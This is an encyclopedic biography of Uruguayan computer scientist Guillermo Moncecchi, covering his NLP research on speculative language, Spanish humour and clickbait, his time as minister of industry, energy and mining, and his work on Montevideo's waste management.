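# Guillermo Moncecchi: natural language processing researcher and public official in Uruguay

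## Education, university posts and government posts

Guillermo Moncecchi is a Uruguayan computer scientist and public official. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI in which computers analyse, translate or produce human language, at the Universidad de la República (Udelar), Uruguay's main public university. He was the country's minister of industry, energy and mining from January 2019 to March 1, 2020. He later ran the environmental department of Montevideo's government and left that post in 2025.

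At Udelar he belongs to the Instituto de Computación (InCo), the engineering faculty's computing institute and home of the university's NLP group. The ministry he led, the Ministerio de Industria, Energía y Minería (MIEM), draws up national policy for industry, energy and mining. It dates from 1907, when President Claudio Williman split a ministry of industries, labour and public instruction off from the old development ministry. The Intendencia de Montevideo governs the department of Montevideo and runs the capital's services, including waste collection. Uruguay's departments are its provinces, but the Intendencia also has administrative departments, each with a director who answers to the intendente, the head of the departmental government.

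### The research field in brief

Much of Moncecchi's research uses supervised learning, which means training a program on examples that people have labelled so that it can label new ones. For example, to build a program that finds speculation in scientific articles, people first read many sentences and mark the ones in which the writer is unsure, and perhaps also the words that show it, such as "may" or "suggests". The program receives each sentence as a set of measurable properties (which words occur, which stand next to them, what part of speech each one is) together with the human mark. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses agree with the marks as often as possible. Finally, the researchers test the program on sentences they have held back, because it can do very well on material it has in effect memorised.

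The texts used for this make up a corpus. A corpus can be plain text, but supervised learning needs a labelled one, and labelling is slow, costly human work. Building labelled corpora is therefore a research task in itself, and Moncecchi has taken part in both this and the training of programs.

### Degrees

Moncecchi's published biographies give neither his first degree nor the year he received it. The Intendencia de Montevideo (2025) gave his title as "Dr. Ing.", and since "Ing." stands for *ingeniero*, he presumably qualified as an engineer before he took a doctorate. His subject was likely computing, given his later career.

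Moncecchi has two doctorates, one in computer science from Udelar and one in language sciences from Paris Ouest, the university at Nanterre now called Paris Nanterre. Both are listed in *Guillermo Moncecchi*, a speaker's biography that the Uruguayan software company GeneXus published for a conference in 2019. The biography doesn't give years, supervisors or thesis titles.

The two degrees probably came from one thesis. In *User:Gmonce*, his undated profile on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Moncecchi mentions "my PhD thesis" in the singular and gives its subject as supervised learning for detecting speculative language (wording that marks a statement as uncertain) in scientific texts. That topic would suit either a computing or a linguistics faculty. French universities also allow a *cotutelle*, an arrangement in which a student writes one thesis under a supervisor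 in each country and both universities award a doctorate.

His papers from those years fit the idea of a joint thesis. The publication list that the Facultad de Ingeniería, Universidad de la República, keeps for its NLP group includes four papers from 2010 to 2014 by Moncecchi, Dina Wonsever and Jean-Luc Minel. Three of them deal with speculative language or with BioScope, a corpus used to study it. Wonsever and Minel are therefore the obvious candidates for supervisors, one on each side of the Atlantic. This evidence is circumstantial, because people also publish with colleagues who never supervised them, and a joint thesis would normally be easier to recognize in an official biography than two separate degrees. The papers place the doctoral work in the early 2010s, and he had certainly finished by 2019.

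### Rank and colleagues at Udelar

In the same wiki profile, Moncecchi gives his rank as associate professor in InCo's NLP group. He wrote the profile after his thesis, which he describes in the past tense, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show what year he reached that rank or whether he has been promoted since.

His work with the group goes back at least to 2009, when he, C. Techera and Diego Garat presented Lavinia, a shared software platform for language processing. The faculty's list includes 17 publications by Moncecchi, from two on Lavinia (a technical report and a symposium paper) to a conference paper of November 2025. Wonsever co-wrote six of them, Garat five, and Aiala Rosá and Minel four each. Luis Chiruzzo, one of the group's most prolific members, co-wrote two, on a corpus of Spanish humour in 2018 and on a clickbait-detection contest in 2025. Younger co-authors appear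 in the later work, including I. Sastre and G. Mordecki with two publications each.

The group works on many topics outside his own research. Chiruzzo has worked for years on translation between Spanish and Guarani, an indigenous language with little text to train on, and in 2022 he and colleagues published a corpus of matching sentences in the two languages. He and Rosá have also built tools for teaching English, including in rural schools. Garat and Wonsever developed a way to remove personal data from court documents automatically. Members regularly compete as RETUYT-InCo in shared tasks, contests in which every team gets the same data and problem.

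Moncecchi kept publishing after his government career began. His listed publications include papers from 2016 and 2018 and two reports from 2020, but nothing from 2019, his one full calendar year as minister. The next gap covers 2022 and 2023. These gaps are not a reliable guide to his public duties, because the list also has nothing from 2011 or 2015 and includes papers from 2025, when he was a city director for part of the year.

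### Minister of industry, energy and mining

According to GeneXus, Moncecchi became minister in January 2019, so he served for about the last fourteen months of Tabaré Vázquez's second presidency. Omar Paganini succeeded him on March 1, 2020, when the government of President Luis Lacalle Pou took office.

Smart City Expo's *Guillermo Moncecchi*, an undated speaker's page from a congress on urban technology, gives him a much longer term as minister, "from 2015 to 2020". He cannot have been minister for that whole period, because Carolina Cosse held the post until the beginning of 2019. GeneXus's biography is also more reliable on this point because the company published it while he was in office, whereas the congress organisers wrote theirs after he had moved to the city government.

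Still, the dates 2015 to 2020 match Vázquez's term, so perhaps whoever wrote the page gave Moncecchi the dates of the whole administration. Or he may have held another senior post in the ministry from 2015, which the biography then merged with his time as minister. That post would most likely be undersecretary (*subsecretario*), the minister's deputy, since a deputy is well placed to take over when a minister leaves before the end of a term. But neither biography mentions such a post, and only an appointment act could settle this. Until then, January 2019 is the safe starting date for his time as minister, and an earlier post at the MIEM is a plausible guess.

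The COVID-19 pandemic reached Uruguay within weeks of the change of government. In 2020 Moncecchi co-wrote two reports for GUIAD-COVID-19, an interdisciplinary group of Uruguayan researchers who analysed data on the epidemic. One report was about contact-tracing apps, and the other, in August, was about superspreading events.

### Director of environmental development in Montevideo

Moncecchi's next known public post was as head of the Intendencia de Montevideo's department of environmental development. Smart City Expo calls him the department's current director but gives no year. In a 2025 publication from the department, the Intendencia listed him as director general, under Intendente Mauricio Zunino.

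It is less clear how long he had been there by then, because the biographies do not give the date of his appointment or say who appointed him. Cosse, his predecessor at the ministry, had gone on to become intendenta of Montevideo. Intendencia de Montevideo's *Montevideo y los objetivos de desarrollo sostenible* (July 2024), a review of the city's progress on the United Nations development goals, lists her in that office with Zunino as interim intendente. Cosse could plausibly have brought him into her administration as a former colleague from the national government, in which case he started before Zunino took over. His interest in the city's services predates 2025, since he and R. Laguna published a dataset of images of waste containers in Montevideo in 2021. That paper is only weak evidence for an early start, because he could have studied the containers as a researcher without being in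 charge of them.

Moncecchi most likely left the job with the outgoing administration in July 2025, when Mario Bergara took office as intendente. The Intendencia de Montevideo's cleaning and waste plan, *Plan Departamental de Limpieza y Gestión de Residuos de Montevideo (2026-2027)* (2025), names Bergara as intendente and Leonardo Herou as director of environmental development.

Moncecchi spoke at Smart City Expo as environment director, in a session on digital solutions for urban resilience, alongside officials responsible for resilience in Panama City and The Hague. Montevideo had a separate department for digital matters, Desarrollo Sostenible e Inteligente ("sustainable and smart development"), created in 2015. In 2020 the Intendencia de Montevideo listed Carlos Leonczuk as the department's director, with other officials in charge of smart cities, information technology and open government.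 Moncecchi was not among them. Smart City Expo's biography credits him with promoting data science as minister, but neither it nor the GeneXus biography mentions a post in digital government or innovation.

### Present role

Moncecchi's current position is uncertain. Herou has succeeded him at the environment department. Moncecchi has not returned to the leadership of his old ministry either. Fernanda Cardona has been minister there since March 1, 2025, with Eugenia Villar as her deputy.

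The latest dated evidence of his work at the university is the November 2025 paper, which he wrote for an international conference on large language models with Garat and Wonsever, two of the colleagues he had worked with longest. It is about frame-semantic parsing, in which a program identifies what kind of situation a sentence describes and who or what plays each part in it. The researchers used in-context learning, which means they put worked examples into the model's prompt instead of training the model again. He was therefore still publishing with the NLP group some months after he left the city government. The faculty's list doesn't include ranks, and the only rank he has stated himself is associate professor, in his undated profile.

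## Research on uncertain, humorous and misleading language

Moncecchi's early research dealt with finite-state methods, which process text by stepping through a fixed set of states. On his wiki page, Gmonce, he mentions studying their use in information extraction, in morphology (the structure of words) and in shallow parsing, which divides a sentence into its basic phrases. He also helped create Lavinia, a website for people who wanted to analyse texts without programming. Techera (2007), in *Lavinia*, described the first version, a degree project that Garat and Moncecchi supervised. Language programs are usually chains of small tools. One splits the text into sentences, another tags each word as a noun or verb, and much of the work is making the output of one fit the next. Techera, Garat and Moncecchi (2009), in *Lavinia*, presented a version that let users assemble such a chain in a browser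 and checked that every tool would get the input it needed. Students used it in a course on language processing. It could not yet display syntax trees, and the team had not measured whether non-programmers found it easy to use.

### Speculative language in scientific texts

A program that collects facts from research articles can easily lose the author's doubts. If a biologist writes that one protein "appears" to activate another, a simple program will store the activation as a fact. In *Recognizing Speculative Language in Research Texts*, Moncecchi (2013) tried to preserve these doubts. He submitted this thesis, supervised by Wonsever and Minel, in March 2013 for both his Uruguayan and French doctorates.

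The thesis splits the problem into two tasks. The first is to find hedge cues, the words that signal uncertainty. A list of such words is not enough, because most have other uses. "Or" occurs 928 times in Moncecchi's training texts but is a hedge cue only 77 times. The second task is to find each cue's scope, the part of the sentence that the uncertainty covers. In "Because the tumour shrank in most patients, the drug may be useful", "may" casts doubt on the drug's usefulness but not on the shrinking.

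Both tasks come down to choosing a label for every word. Here is an invented sentence with its labels:

| Word | Cue label | Scope of "suggest" | Scope of "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | O | O | O |
| tests | O | O | O |
| suggest | B | F | O |
| that | O | O | O |
| the | O | O | O |
| drug | O | O | O |
| may | B | O | F |
| slow | O | O | O |
| the | O | O | O |
| disease | O | L | L |

In the cue column, B marks the first word of a cue, I marks any later words, such as "that" in "indicate that", and O marks words outside any cue. In the scope columns, F and L mark the first and last words of the scope, and O marks every other word. The scope of "may" lies inside the scope of "suggest", so each cue needs its own scope column. In the passive version, "the disease may be slowed", the scope would start at "the disease", because the subject of a passive verb is the thing acted on.

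Moncecchi trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that picks the most probable sequence of labels for a whole sentence instead of labelling each word separately. At first the model used simple properties, such as the words within two places on either side of each word. He then ran it on texts he had set aside from training, studied its mistakes and wrote rules that might have prevented them. Under one rule, the proposed scope of a hedging verb was the verb phrase that contains it.

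*Improving Speculative Language Detection using Linguistic Knowledge* (Moncecchi, Minel and Wonsever, 2012) explains that the label a rule proposed was usually added as a property of the word, and the statistical model learned during training when to follow it. This suits rules that are often right but have exceptions, as most rules about language do. Only a few rules overrode the model. If the model marked a scope with no end, or with two beginnings, a repair rule chose a suitable phrase from the syntax tree instead.

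The texts came from BioScope, a corpus of English biomedical writing in which annotators had marked cues and scopes. Moncecchi used its 1,273 abstracts and kept about a fifth of the material for the final test. The abstracts contain 11,871 sentences, nearly 18% of them speculative. The scores below are F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the program's finds that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds).

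| Task and test material | Baseline | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Cues, BioScope abstracts | 0.868 | 0.915 |
| Scopes with the correct cues supplied, BioScope abstracts | 0.737 | 0.852 |
| Cues and scopes together, BioScope abstracts | 0.704 | 0.785 |
| Cues, CoNLL-2010 articles | 0.753 | 0.799 |
| Cues and scopes together, CoNLL-2010 articles | 0.412 | 0.547 |

After the CoNLL-2010 contest, which covered the same two tasks, Moncecchi tested his system on its data. His results came close to the best entrants' scores of 0.813 for cues and 0.573 for cues with scopes, but did not beat them. All the systems scored lower on this data, probably because the test sentences came from full articles, which contain cues and writing habits that abstracts lack.

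The linguistic knowledge helped mainly with scopes. Syntax information and the repair rules each brought a statistically significant gain, and the repairs mattered a great deal: without them, the best version scored 0.635 instead of 0.852. For cues, the significant gain came from a better choice of ordinary word properties. Information about cues that occur together added only 0.004 when Moncecchi repeated the experiment on ten different splits of the corpus, which could be chance. (In the thesis abstract he gives the total gain on cues as 2.5 points, but his table for the test abstracts shows 4.7.)

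The method also carried the risk that a person writing rules to fix particular mistakes would fix only those mistakes. This happened to some extent in the last two rounds of changes, which raised the scope score on the texts Moncecchi was studying from 0.860 to 0.885 but lowered it on the unseen test abstracts from 0.852 to 0.831.

The program's most serious weakness was in recognising new cues. The test abstracts contained eleven occurrences of cues that had not appeared in training, and it missed them all. It still scored well overall because about 98% of the test cues were already familiar. It also could not detect doubt that a writer expresses without a cue word, for example by admitting a limitation of the method. The linguist Ken Hyland had estimated that about 15% of speculative sentences are of this kind.

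Some of the program's errors reflected inconsistent annotation in BioScope. The program missed the cue "unknown" in 9 of 11 cases, but the annotators themselves marked no cue in one sentence where the mechanisms "are unknown" and marked one in an almost identical sentence.

Handmade properties and repair rules are now obsolete. Given a plain instruction, a large language model can extract a claim and identify how firmly the author asserts it, without a separate syntax parser. But BioScope's labels are still inconsistent, so any program that researchers score against it will lose points wherever the annotators contradicted themselves.

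### Humour in Spanish tweets

Inconsistent labels are a bigger problem with jokes, because annotators have no accepted definition of humour to follow. Moncecchi and his colleagues let each volunteer use their own definition.

In 2016 they presented their first attempt, a classifier for Spanish tweets. For *Is This a Joke?*, Castro, Cubero and colleagues (2017) collected 16,488 tweets from nine joke accounts and 22,875 from nine accounts that posted news, reflections or curious facts. Volunteers labelled the tweets from the joke accounts, and the team counted all the others as not humorous. The classifier used features such as slang, exclamation marks, animal names, dialogue and verbs in the first or second person. The best version used a support vector machine, an algorithm for finding the boundary that best separates two classes. It reached an F-score of 0.755, with a precision of 84% and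 a recall of 69%.

That result is weaker than it looks because, with so few accounts and with non-jokes from only three genres, a program can do well by telling a chatty tweet from a headline. The authors warned that the corpus had little variety of humour and that some of the properties might not work elsewhere.

*A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2017; final version July 2018) describes an attempt to improve on earlier work. The team collected 12,000 tweets from fifty humorous accounts and another 12,000 at random from Spanish-language Twitter. When volunteers voted too many of them not humorous, the team added 4,500 more from the humorous accounts. The finished corpus has 27,282 tweets.

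Volunteers labelled the tweets on a public website between March 8 and 27, 2018. For each tweet, they said whether it was *meant* to be funny and, if so, chose one of five emoji to show how funny they found it. The earlier website had not separated these questions clearly, so a failed joke could end up in the same category as a news item. Each visitor started with three tweets whose answers were obvious, and the team discarded the labels of people who got them wrong. The remaining 107,634 labels, about four per tweet, came from 1,271 people, eleven of whom supplied nearly half.

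By majority vote, 27% of the tweets were humorous. To measure how far the volunteers agreed, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more than random labelling would produce. For humour it was 0.5710, so volunteers disagreed about 43% as often as they would have by chance. Roughly two thirds of all labels were "not humorous", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time (2 × ⅔ × ⅓). Two volunteers who saw the same tweet therefore disagreed about 19% of the time (0.43 × 44%).

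Castro and colleagues called this acceptable agreement. Krippendorff's own rule of thumb is stricter, with a minimum of 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The agreement was still clearly higher than the earlier corpus's 0.3654.

A classifier that copied one volunteer perfectly would therefore still disagree with another on about a fifth of the tweets. Training on the majority vote removes some of that noise, but with only four votes per tweet, one person often decides the result. This makes a small difference in score between two good classifiers weak evidence that one recognises humour better. Raw accuracy is also misleading, because a program that labelled every tweet as not humorous would be right about 71% of the time.

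The volunteers agreed far less on *how* funny the tweets were, with an alpha of 0.1625. Even the eleven most active reached only 0.2635. The team concluded that a program cannot assign one correct funniness score if people do not share one. It would make more sense to predict the spread of opinions or a particular reader's taste, but four labels per tweet are too few for that. The team suggested starting with the 1,001 tweets in the corpus that have at least six labels.

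The corpus later became the basis of HAHA (Humor Analysis based on Human Annotation), a contest in which teams detected and rated humour in Spanish tweets. The publication list of the Facultad de Ingeniería, Universidad de la República, includes overviews of the 2018, 2019 and 2021 editions. Castro, Chiruzzo and Rosá co-wrote all three, and Garat co-wrote the 2019 overview. Moncecchi contributed to the data and the first classifier but did not co-write any of the overviews.

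Language models have made the hand-picked properties used in 2016 obsolete here too, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text can detect wordplay and irony that a count of exclamation marks cannot. Readers still disagree with one another, which limits what a score on this corpus can mean.

### Clickbait in Spanish-language news

Moncecchi's collaborators took the opposite approach to labelling clickbait and wrote a strict definition first. The work began as Gabriel Mordecki's master's thesis at Udelar, which Javier Couto and Moncecchi supervised. Universidad de la República's *Tesis Premiadas 2025* (2025) lists the thesis among the engineering faculty's prize winners.

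In *Te Ahorré Un Click* ("I saved you a click"), a paper from a November 2024 conference, Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) define clickbait as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious enough to click. By this definition, "find out the price of the dollar today" is clickbait even if the article gives the price in its first line, but a lurid headline that tells the whole story is not. Other researchers use the word more broadly. The guidelines that García-Ferrero and Altuna (2024) used in *NoticIA*, a Spanish dataset for summarising clickbait articles, also include sensationalist, exaggerated and misleading headlines.

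Annotators cannot know what a journalist intended, so they asked whether the teaser omitted something that its usual readers would not already know. The answer can depend on the date. In June 2020, a headline saying that a golfer had tested positive for coronavirus at a tournament was not clickbait, because the tournament's first case was news whoever the player was. By November, a headline saying that "a Real Madrid player" had tested positive before a match was clickbait, because matches went ahead anyway and readers wanted to know which player would miss it. The rule was to label doubtful cases as not clickbait.

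The dataset, TA1C, contains 3,500 tweets by 18 news outlets, some international and the rest from twelve countries. The team sampled them from more than half a million tweets it collected between October 2020 and October 2021. This design avoids a flaw of several earlier datasets, which took clickbait from one set of websites and ordinary headlines from another. Programs trained on those datasets could score almost perfectly by learning to recognise the source, much as the 2016 humour classifier may have learned to recognise news.

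Three people labelled every tweet. Their agreement was 0.825 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Earlier clickbait studies with yes-or-no labels had reported between 0.36 and 0.73. The strict definition probably explains much of the higher agreement, but the annotators were also unusually well prepared. Two had co-written the paper, the third was a communication specialist, and they had discussed their disagreements on a trial batch of 100 tweets. The result shows that trained people can apply the definition consistently, but not that ordinary readers would apply it the same way. It also can't be fairly compared with the humour corpus's 0.5710, because hundreds of strangers labelled that corpus with almost no instructions.

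Mordecki and colleagues then tested several kinds of program on 700 of the tweets:

| System | F-score for clickbait |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a direct question | 0.37 |
| Rule: any text with a question mark is clickbait | 0.41 |
| Handmade properties with a decision-tree method (XGBoost) | 0.69 |
| BETO, after further training on TA1C | 0.84 |

BETO is a Spanish version of BERT, a fairly small language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. BETO found 89% of the clickbait tweets, while GPT-4 found 25%. Of the tweets BETO flagged, 80% were clickbait.

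The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest, and the test put the model at a disadvantage even at the time. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether a headline was clickbait without giving it their definition or any examples, while BETO had 2,100 labelled tweets to learn from. GPT-4 therefore had to rely on the usual meaning of "clickbait", although the paper's main point was that people mean different things by the word. The experiment shows that a general model's default idea of clickbait differed from the researchers' definition, but not how well a large model, especially one from 2026, would do if given that definition.

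In 2025 Mordecki, Moncecchi and five Udelar colleagues organised a contest based on the dataset at IberLEF, which *Overview of IberLEF 2025* (González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra, 2025) describes as an annual evaluation campaign for language processing in Spanish and other Iberian languages. The contest had two tasks (IberLEF, 2025). The first was to detect clickbait, with all 3,500 existing tweets available for developing systems and 700 new ones for testing them. The second was "spoiling", in which a program received a clickbait tweet and its article and had to supply the missing information in at most 280 characters. For a headline about the price of the dollar in Argentina, a good spoiler is "145 pesos". For one about whether COVID-19 vaccination will be compulsory, it is "no answer", because the article does not contain that information.

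The organisers preferred spoiling clickbait to hiding it because serious outlets now also use it for important news, which a filter would hide. Once a spoiler supplies the missing information, readers can decide whether the story itself interests them.

Spoilers are harder to score than yes-or-no labels. The contest used automatic measures that compare a program's answer with one written by a person. One of these, BLEU-4, counts matching runs of up to four words, so it is poorly suited to an answer like "145 pesos", which has only two words. The organisers therefore planned to have people rate a sample of answers from the ten best systems for fluency, accuracy and conciseness. In *Evaluation phase results*, Chiruzzo, posting as luischir (2025), released the automatic scores on June 3, 2025, when the human ratings were still to come.

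The spoiling task reflects the influence of large language models. TA1C let programs copy spoilers from the article or write their own, which these models do well, whereas a similar English-language contest in 2023 accepted only copied ones. For detection, researchers can now put the definition, the borderline rules and a few examples in a prompt. They have less need for thousands of labelled tweets to train the model, but still need them to check whether it applies the definition correctly.

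Moncecchi's other recent work has also moved towards these models. He and Rosá supervised Ignacio Sastre's degree project on using them to answer questions about institutional documents. In 2024 the three presented "derivation prompting", a logic-based method for improving systems in which a model answers questions using retrieved documents.

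## Work as minister and as Montevideo's environment director

Moncecchi was undersecretary at the MIEM by August 2017, well over a year before he became minister. He has that title in *Moncecchi* (2017), an interview that CUTI, Uruguay's information technology chamber, republished from the news outlet El Espectador.

### Energy and industry policy

According to GeneXus, the minister was responsible for industry, mining, energy, telecommunications and support for small and medium-sized firms. The biggest change in energy, the move to renewable power, came before Moncecchi became minister. His successor, Omar Paganini, told fDi Intelligence that it followed an agreement among several parties in 2010. By 2017 renewables supplied 95% of Uruguay's electricity, with about 45% from hydropower, 30% from wind, 20% from biomass and 1–2% from solar.

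In April 2019 pv magazine (2019), a trade publication on solar power, asked Moncecchi why solar had grown so little in a country that had been one of Latin America's pioneers. He said the strategy had been to try several sources and expand whichever made most economic sense. Wind had taken the largest share because Uruguay turned out to be windier than people thought. Solar had just over 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity and accounted for 2% of generation. Moncecchi expected falling panel prices to make solar more attractive, but he planned no immediate auctions, in which companies compete to build plants and sell their power, because he saw no sense in adding to the country's considerable electricity surplus.

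The solar industry blamed its stagnation on Uruguay building too much wind power. Moncecchi agreed that wind had taken the room solar might have filled, but he and the industry disagreed about whether that was a mistake. Picking the cheapest source at each step is a defensible rule, but it favours whatever is cheap in the years when a country builds most. Solar panel prices fell by more than 20% in 2018 alone, by which time Uruguay had little left to replace.

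Moncecchi said electric vehicles, exports and industrial demand could use up the surplus, though he thought increasing industrial demand would be difficult at the time. He prioritized vehicles over storage because they could charge at night from wind turbines. This would help solar power less, since it produces nothing at night. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that new solar auctions might be five years away.

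He also defended the investment law, which gives tax benefits to companies that install their own panels, and said the government had made a great effort to improve it. A reader commenting under the interview disagreed, writing that the law had promoted solar until October 2018 but the new version did not, and that several solar firms had laid off staff. The reader also denied that private companies were selling each other power under long-term contracts, which Moncecchi had said already happened with wind, and accused the state electricity company, UTE, of blocking them. One comment is weak evidence, but both claims could be checked against the text of the law and UTE's records.

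UTE returned to solar sooner than Moncecchi had suggested in the interview, where he mentioned only one park for the short term, a 10 MW project by a public company. Six months later, UTE was looking for a developer for a 65 MW plant at Punta del Tigre, according to PV Tech's *Uruguay on the lookout for developers of 65MWp solar project* (2019). It is unclear whether Moncecchi had any part in that decision. A large expansion took longer than the five years he had accepted as a guess. Dialogue Earth later put solar at 2% of the mix. In July 2026 the current minister, Fernanda Cardona, announced 500 MW of new renewable capacity by February 2030, with an emphasis on solar, according to pv magazine's *Uruguay plans 500 MW of new renewables by 2030* (2026).

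The ministry's Industrial Fund also ran during his term, but he did not create it. According to MIEM's *Fondo Industrial Convocatoria 2019* (2020), the fund had supported more than 330 companies since 2011 with grants covering part of a project's cost. In 2019 it had 20.3 million pesos (US$541,370) to award and received 55 applications.

Smart City Expo's biography credits him with data science work as minister but gives no programme, date or budget for it. The closest record is a 2017 interview with CUTI in which he said, as undersecretary, that he wanted Uruguay to train more people, open new markets and get better at moving university research into companies. He announced no programme or funding for this.

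### The waste plan and the failed loan

In Montevideo, Moncecchi's department followed a 2020–2025 strategy called Montevideo Más Verde ("a greener Montevideo"). In the Intendencia de Montevideo's *Desarrollo Ambiental*, the city committed to basing its decisions on data, publishing all the data it used, and following every complaint until staff had solved the problem. It also gave up the idea that every neighbourhood should have the same equipment. Where possible, residents would sort their waste into containers on their own property. Elsewhere, the city would keep fewer street containers and send trucks more often if necessary.

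Moncecchi presented the investment plan for waste in December 2021, so he was already speaking for the city's environmental policy more than three years before the 2025 publication that lists him as director. Most of the money was to come from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which finances development projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. The bank would lend US$70 million for the sixth stage of Montevideo's urban sanitation programme, with another US$12.35 million from local funds. In Intendencia de Montevideo's *Programa de Saneamiento Urbano de Montevideo Etapa VI*, the city assigned US$47.4 million of the loan to cleaning and waste:

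| Measure | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Change of collection method | 13.9 |
| Vandal-resistant containers in some neighbourhoods | 8.9 |
| Sorting plants | 8.3 |
| Fixed and mobile ecocentres (drop-off recycling centres) | 5.3 |
| Smart centre for cleaning and waste management | 4.7 |
| Institutional strengthening and an environmental observatory | 3.0 |
| Composting | 2.0 |
| Montevideo Integra (reuse of furniture and appliances) | 1.3 |

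A reposted thread about the December presentation lists US$3.1 million for the ecocentres instead of US$5.3 million. The city warned that individual amounts could still change within the fixed totals, so the two figures may come from different drafts.

The smart centre was to monitor the plan. Staff would see in real time where each container was, its daily load, when a truck had last emptied it and the condition of the fleet, so they could send a crew at once (Intendencia de Montevideo, *El trabajo por una Montevideo Más Verde, más limpia y saludable*, 2022). The observatory was for open data, and the city now publishes its cleaning figures in the environmental section of its data site, Montevidata.

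The IDB approved the loan in November 2021. The loan still needed 21 votes in the Junta Departamental, the department's legislature, because later administrations would have to repay it. The Frente Amplio, the city's governing party, did not have enough votes alone. In February 2022 the legislature voted unanimously to seek another 70 days for negotiations, La Mañana reported. The vote on the loan failed in April.

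The main criticism came from the Partido Nacional (2022), which opposed the city government and held the national presidency. Its councillors objected that nearly 70% of a sanitation loan was going to cleaning. By their count, the sewerage works would reach only 2,000 residents, compared with the 80,000 planned for the same five years in the city's master plan. They argued that a loan residents would repay over 25 years should fund lasting infrastructure, and proposed moving part of the US$25 million for trucks, containers, maintenance and publicity to sewerage.

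Intendenta Carolina Cosse replied that the opposition did not want to let the city clean, according to El Observador. The Intendencia de Montevideo said in its May 2022 bulletin that it had first proposed a US$120 million programme, but the national economy ministry had capped the debt at US$70 million. The bulletin said the city then accepted the Partido Nacional's request for US$12 million in extra sewerage works, but the party then asked for US$52 million, which the city could not cover from its budget. Neither published reply quotes Moncecchi.

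The opposition was right about how the loan was divided, since 68% was for waste management. Its argument about lasting infrastructure was reasonable for trucks and publicity but weaker for sorting plants and ecocentres, which a city can use for decades. Not everyone on the national government's side agreed with the opposition. El Observador reported that the environment minister, Adrián Peña, had urged support for the loan and that Ciudadanos, a group in the coalition, would vote for it.

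In June 2022 Uruguay asked the IDB to drop the waste component, according to *Programa de Saneamiento Urbano (PSU) Etapa VI* by Rezzano, Brusa and colleagues. The legislature approved the loan agreement on December 23, according to Presidencia de Uruguay. The city kept the full US$70 million but had to spend it on sanitation, drainage and administering those services, according to the IDB's *Urban Sanitation Program (PSU) Stage VI*. For waste, the bank offered only technical help. In December 2021 it had agreed to help write an action plan, which is the subject of the IDB's *Improved Waste Management and Sanitation Systems*. In November 2022 it approved a US$150,000 grant for new technology and changes in residents' habits, described in the IDB's *Innovation applied to Solid Waste management in Montevideo*.

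The city's fallback, called "Plan V", dropped the semi-automatic sorting plant, new work for about 400 waste pickers, and home collection in neighbourhoods such as Malvín, Carrasco and Lezica. It kept cheaper measures, including mobile ecocentres, large bags for recyclables and the gradual replacement of containers.

Some of this plan went ahead. *Limpieza y Recolección de Residuos 2024* (Intendencia de Montevideo, 2025) lists ecocentres that the city opened in Buceo and Prado in 2023 and mobile ones from February 2024. The ecocentres had 40,085 users in 2024 and took in 789 tonnes of material, less than a thousandth of the 1.16 million tonnes that the city sent to final disposal that year. The amount sent to final disposal was 12% higher than in 2023. The city also tracked its vehicles by satellite and kept online records of emptied containers and complaints, which covered part of what the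 smart centre was meant to do.

### Reporting an overflowing container

A resident who finds an overflowing container sends a photo and the location to a city WhatsApp number. The city then sends a crew with a *motocarro*, a motorcycle with a cargo unit behind it, to clear the waste. The vehicles replaced horse-drawn carts under a programme that gives waste pickers formal jobs, according to the Intendencia de Montevideo's *Mejorar el flujo de información con la ciudadanía ante denuncias de limpieza*. On New Year's Day 2023, up to 25 motocarros were working the morning shift (Intendencia de Montevideo, 2023).

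This system deals with one report at a time, but some containers overflow repeatedly. If the container is too small or the truck comes too rarely, the pavement can be covered again a few days after a crew clears it. The city said it was constantly making changes at these sites, but that the people who complained did not necessarily know about them.

The city tried to address this through the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance whose members make public commitments on transparency and participation and report on them. It committed to a "differential response" for repeated complaints. The idea came out of an online meeting in October 2023 with 35 people from civil society and 17 officials, according to Intendencia de Montevideo's *Informe 1er Plan Local de Gobierno Abierto de Montevideo 2023* (2025). According to Prada's *Inception Report*, the original idea was to send people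 different messages depending on their zone and the kind of complaint, and to explain what the city had done.

Officials were to define the problem by June 2024, have the new system running by March 2025 and evaluate it by the end of May 2025. The people responsible were Federico Defranco, who represented Moncecchi's department on the city's data committee, and Juan José Prada, the city's manager of smart-city technology. Moncecchi headed the department in charge, but his name does not appear in the commitment.

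The city met this commitment only in part. It analysed the WhatsApp complaints and published the results on Montevidata, but for the new response system, Intendencia de Montevideo's *Mejoras en la comunicación ante denuncias de limpieza* (2025) mainly lists changes to waste collection. Santiago Vázquez, Casabó and Abayubá got containers on residents' own property. Ciudad Vieja, Centro and Cordón got more frequent collection and a campaign asking people to put out their rubbish at set times. The city also ran a Facebook campaign about garden waste. These measures may have removed some causes of complaints, but they don't explain to someone who has complained five times what the city has done about it.

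The city postponed the evaluation to the second half of 2025 because the new programmes had started only in late 2024 and early 2025 and there was too little data. Prada's *End of Commitment Report* rates overall progress as "substantial" but the gains in information and participation as "marginal". Prada had helped to run the project, so the low rating is more convincing than the high one. The city judged the whole open-government plan to be good but not ambitious.

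The city sorted complaints by zone and category and tracked their numbers over time. The documents on the commitment describe this as ordinary data processing, with no mention of machine learning. A program trained on labelled photos could judge whether a container is overflowing before an employee opens the message. The image dataset that Moncecchi and Laguna published in 2021 might suit that purpose, but the city's account of the service does not mention a connection to it.

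The Intendencia de Montevideo's *Tomo Planificación Estratégica* attributes the city's data strategy to a committee that worked across departments. It also reports that the city received silver certification from What Works Cities, a Bloomberg foundation programme that assesses how city governments use data.

### How well the cleaning service worked

In its May 2022 bulletin, the Intendencia de Montevideo maintained that the city was already cleaner, citing better collection and growing satisfaction with the WhatsApp service. The best figure it reported was for December 31, 2022, when crews had emptied 95.8% of containers within the previous 48 hours.

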